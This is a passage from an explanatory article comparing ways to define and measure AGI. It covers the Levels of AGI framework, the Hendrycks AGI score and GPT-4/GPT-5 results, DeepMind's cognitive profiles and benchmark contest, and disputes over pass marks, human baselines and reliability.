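| Criterion | What it asks | Result for the levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent testers agree on the outcome? | partial | it describes a future benchmark but does not supply one |
| Generality | Does the definition itself require breadth? | high | generality has its own axis |
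| Explicitness on autonomy | Is it clear whether a system must act on its own? | high | autonomy has a separate scale |
| Reference standard | Is the comparison precise enough to test? | partial | the human percentiles need more detail |
| Procedural stability | Will a rating mean the same thing later? | partial | versions are public, but no procedure governs changes |
| Governance | Who writes, certifies and revises it, and with what interests? | no mark | the company's researchers wrote it and made the only ratings; nobody outside can verify or appeal them |

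Aguilera Briones rated the levels above OpenAI's charter definition, which received "partial" on every criterion. Two other definitions scored higher on operationalizability and on the reference standard. One compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and the other, by the AI researcher François Chollet, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

The marks are the judgment of one person, Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, wrote the rules and applied them, and who says that independent scorers still need to test the method. The high mark "Levels of AGI" received for generality looks doubtful under the audit's own rules. These give "high" to a definition that fixes its range of domains in advance and "partial" to one that lets whoever applies it choose the tasks. "Levels of AGI" requires breadth but lists no domains, and it calls for testers to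 keep adding tasks. OpenAI's charter lost marks for much the same reason, since it does not specify which occupations count.

The governance finding is more secure because it rests on facts about who did what. It does not show bias. Aguilera Briones says it is no evidence of a strategic motive behind the "Emerging" rating, and "Levels of AGI" gave Google's own Bard the same modest level as its rivals. The concern is about what would happen in a disputed case with money at stake. For comparison, the audit describes a 2025 contract that requires an outside panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

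Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed that an independent third party audit the test tasks and results, and that testers keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. If Google DeepMind did this, outsiders could check a rating, but the company's researchers would still control the definition and could revise it.

### What counts as superhuman

Level 5 requires a system to outperform "100% of humans". Taken literally, this is impossible to test because it would mean testing everyone. Chess has world rankings that identify the strongest players, but most cognitive tasks have nothing similar. For their own method, Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best score in the human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Even a highly representative sample would probably miss some of what people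 can do.

A deeper problem is that the best individual may be the wrong standard of comparison, because people achieve most large things, such as a new field of science, by working together. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues instead compare superintelligence with large organizations of experts. They note that one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so comparing it with one person would be odd.

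They also say roughly how large an organization they mean. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts' work would total at least 100,000 person-years, about the scale of an entire specialized research field or a large corporation.

The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The cutoff is there because human performance rises as tools and education improve, as Lupyan's schoolchildren also illustrate. Without a cutoff, people could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. "Levels of AGI" sets no such date, so its Level 5 becomes harder to reach as people get better tools, unless testers forbid those tools.

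The newer standard better describes what most people fear or hope for from superintelligence, and it partly addresses Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint that AGI is defined only in terms of individuals. It is even harder to test, since no one will assemble 20,000 experts for a decade to provide a baseline. Genewein and colleagues present it as an informal characterization and do not propose changing the levels.

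## Attempts to measure systems against the levels

Nobody appears to have published a test that assigns AI systems to the levels. Researchers have proposed two substitutes, a percentage score in 2025 and a plan for cognitive profiles in 2026. Both settle some questions that "Levels of AGI" left open, but unlike the framework, neither compares systems with skilled adults.

### What a benchmark would need

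Morris and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would cover language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social skills and creativity. It would also test whether a system can learn new skills, since developers can't prepare it for every use, and whether it asks for help when it needs to, which requires some awareness of its limits.

Morris and colleagues also wanted open-ended and interactive tasks, even where a person has to judge the result. They suspected these tasks resemble real work better than standard AI metrics or adapted human intelligence tests do. Testers would keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Morris and colleagues leaned toward including dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, under controlled conditions, but admitted that a public test might help malicious developers train systems in those skills.

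The plan doesn't specify which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. Changing the required share alone can move a system's rating by two levels. Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99.5, 99, 96, 94, 92, 91, 60, 55, 40 and 20. Suppose also that its worst result still beats an unskilled person. Its rating is the highest level it reaches on the required share of the tests.

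| Level | Tests on which the system reaches it | Pass mark: more than half | Pass mark: 80% | Pass mark: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | 10 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2: Competent | 8 | pass | pass | fail |
| 3: Expert | 6 | pass | fail | fail |
| 4: Exceptional | 2 | fail | fail | fail |

This system rates as an Expert AGI under a simple majority rule, Competent under an 80% rule, and Emerging under a 90% rule, which is the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

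Compulsory tasks could matter just as much. If the 20th-percentile result is for learning new skills, and Level 2 requires competence in that task, the system is Emerging even under majority rule. Morris and colleagues had grounds for such a requirement, since they call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality. But a single test could then outweigh the other nine, so it would have to measure the ability to learn new skills very well.

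### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on a fixed list of ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from statistical patterns in a century of test results. More than 30 researchers wrote the paper, including Gary Marcus, whose earlier tests were discussed in "Levels of AGI".

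| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each mark is the sum of smaller ones. GPT-5's mark of 7 for reasoning includes full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, and half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern. The model got no marks for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

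A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which the tested GPT-4 lacked. Both models scored zero on storage because neither could reliably retain new information, such as what a user had said the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem not to have published official scores for any model newer than GPT-5. Their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so GPT-5's score of 57% is little guide to current systems. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the method consists of task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed dataset. The lack of a fixed dataset makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals.

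Hendrycks and colleagues raised some of the main objections themselves. Their examples are specific to English, and equal weighting is only one of several reasonable choices. Changing the weights has a modest effect on GPT-5's score. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower it to about 52%, and dropping speed would raise it to 60%. More seriously, a total can hide a severe weakness. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise publishing the full profile alongside the score.

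The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later system that solves open problems couldn't score higher there. Aguilera Briones rated this definition easier to test than the levels, and it probably is, but it can't separate Expert from Exceptional performance. GPT-5's score of 57% measures it against a description of what an educated adult can do, and doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of adults. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that such benchmarks lack robust human comparisons, and add that existing ones don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

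### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell's group, which includes three of the framework's eight authors, proposed profiling each system across ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

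Testers would first give a system a range of private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, testers would work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

Two of the possible profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe resemble levels in the framework, although they don't make this link. A system above the human median in all ten faculties is similar to a Competent AGI, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten is similar to an Exceptional AGI. They also say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Requiring every faculty is stricter than the framework's "most tasks". If the ten percentiles in the earlier example were scores on the ten faculties, the system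 would fall short on two of them.

This is also a harder standard than being better than half of all people. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten (1 in 2¹⁰). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fail.

The problem of setting a pass mark also arises within each faculty, however. A memory score combines many tasks, so a system might fail a good number of them and still beat the median person overall. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the results, but they mention simple aggregation and a statistical model that estimates an underlying ability from the pattern of answers.

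The proposal's profiles were hypothetical, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published one for a real system since. Many of the abilities the proposal listed lacked good tests, so Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The contest produced benchmarks. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes winning the executive-functions track with a teammate. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on a site about software tools, reports that one grand prize went to a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, which is close to one of the metacognitive skills Morris and colleagues had asked for. It also reports that online commenters attacked another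 winner as AI-generated, which is a reason to check that test carefully but not proof that it is bad. Even a good test of one faculty is far from enough for a profile, which needs tests of all ten and a large human sample for each.

In the meantime, the company's statements about how close AI is to AGI remain expert opinion. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg said in September 2026 that it was premature to claim AGI had arrived. Legg co-directs the institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Its launch essay acknowledged that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and predicted that these gaps would close soon. A published profile would let outsiders check both claims. The essay also defined AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, so it too requires more than "most".

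### Skilled adults or all adults

Burnell and colleagues replaced skilled adults with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which could make the standard for programming much lower.

Suppose 10% of such a sample can code, and they all outscore everyone else on a coding test. The coders fill the top 10 percentiles, so the median coder is at the 95th. A system at the sample's 50th percentile would match the typical adult and might not be able to write a working program. A system at the 99th percentile would outperform only 90% of the coders, so the original standard would rate it Expert, not Exceptional.

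The two standards are nearly the same for skills that almost everyone in the sample has, such as reading. But Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy also includes specialized skills. They count legal, medical and coding knowledge under memory, and their problem-solving faculty covers problems in particular domains. For these skills, testers could also report a percentile among people with the relevant training, though recruiting enough specialists for each test would cost more.

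The new taxonomy also makes it less clear whether physical tasks count. The original levels exclude them, but the taxonomy lists control of a body or robot under "generation". A chatbot might therefore lose marks for having no body, which would not count against it under the original framework.

### Isolated faculties or real tasks

Burnell and colleagues want tasks that each isolate one faculty, so that testers can see where a system is weak. This departs from the earlier preference for complex tasks that people value. Morris and colleagues had warned that tests from psychology may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person. Someone who does well on an abstract memory test probably has a good memory in general, but a model may have learned only how to handle that kind of test. The warning also applies to the AGI score, which adapts human test batteries.

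Good results on a more realistic exam may not carry over to a job either. In 2025, David Rein of the testing organization Model Evaluation and Threat Research said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that the benchmarks reported by companies reveal little about real-world capabilities, although they help compare models.

Burnell and colleagues reply that the two kinds of test are complementary. Cognitive tests help explain why a system fails, while tests of complete workflows help people decide whether to deploy it and predict its economic effects. This division is sensible, and they say that cognitive tests can't replace workflow tests. But they also concede that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical performance. Until researchers show this, an above-median profile would be evidence, but not proof,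 that a system is a Competent AGI, because the original level refers to cognitive tasks themselves, preferably ones that people value.

The two groups also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some tools as "capability contortions", which cover up a weakness without removing it. For example, web search may hide a model's unreliable recall, and a very long input may stand in for lasting memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they accept that web access would spoil a test of historical memory.

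Testing the whole system fits the framework's first principle, which is to judge what a system can do and not how it does it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that long inputs fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Testers can check this by including tasks of that length. If a system with no lasting memory completes them as well as skilled people do, there is no reason under the framework to mark it down.

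### Uneven systems and unreliable ones

The pass mark matters so much because AI systems get expert results on some tasks and weak ones on others. A system at the 85th percentile on all ten tests in the earlier example would be Competent under every pass mark. The more uneven a system's results are, the more its level depends on choices that Morris and colleagues left to future testers.

Published benchmarks may make systems look more evenly capable than they are. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that AI improves fastest where developers have plenty of training data and good tests. They found that the benchmarks released with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 largely neglect abilities such as metacognition, mental flexibility and social reasoning. A level assigned from those results would therefore mostly reflect the models' strengths.

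One example from Mineault and colleagues is a small app for practicing chess endgames. The models they tried could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a working board, but often filled it with illegal positions. The code already included chess software that could have caught these errors. The researchers thought developers might soon fix this flaw, but argued that such failures are hard to predict.

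Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out while playing. In mid-2026 ARC Prize (2026), which runs the benchmark, still described the games as hard for AI, yet Forrester reports that AI has solved them. This supports the original call for a benchmark that keeps changing, and it means that a rating needs to include the date and the version of the test.

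The levels also don't specify how often a system must succeed at a task. Mineault and colleagues measure the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Anthropic's Mythos succeeds half the time on tasks of up to 16 hours, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4. At an 80% success rate, the limit is only about a fifth as long, or roughly three hours for Mythos. A tester who requires 50% success would therefore credit Mythos with a full day's programming task, but not one who requires 80%. Comparing its success rate with that of skilled programmers on the same tasks would be fairer than either cutoff, since people fail at long tasks too.

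In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a benchmark of 544 prompts that directly tests reliability by checking whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It may expose weaknesses that harder exams miss, but consistency on easy questions is only part of what a cognitive profile would have to measure.
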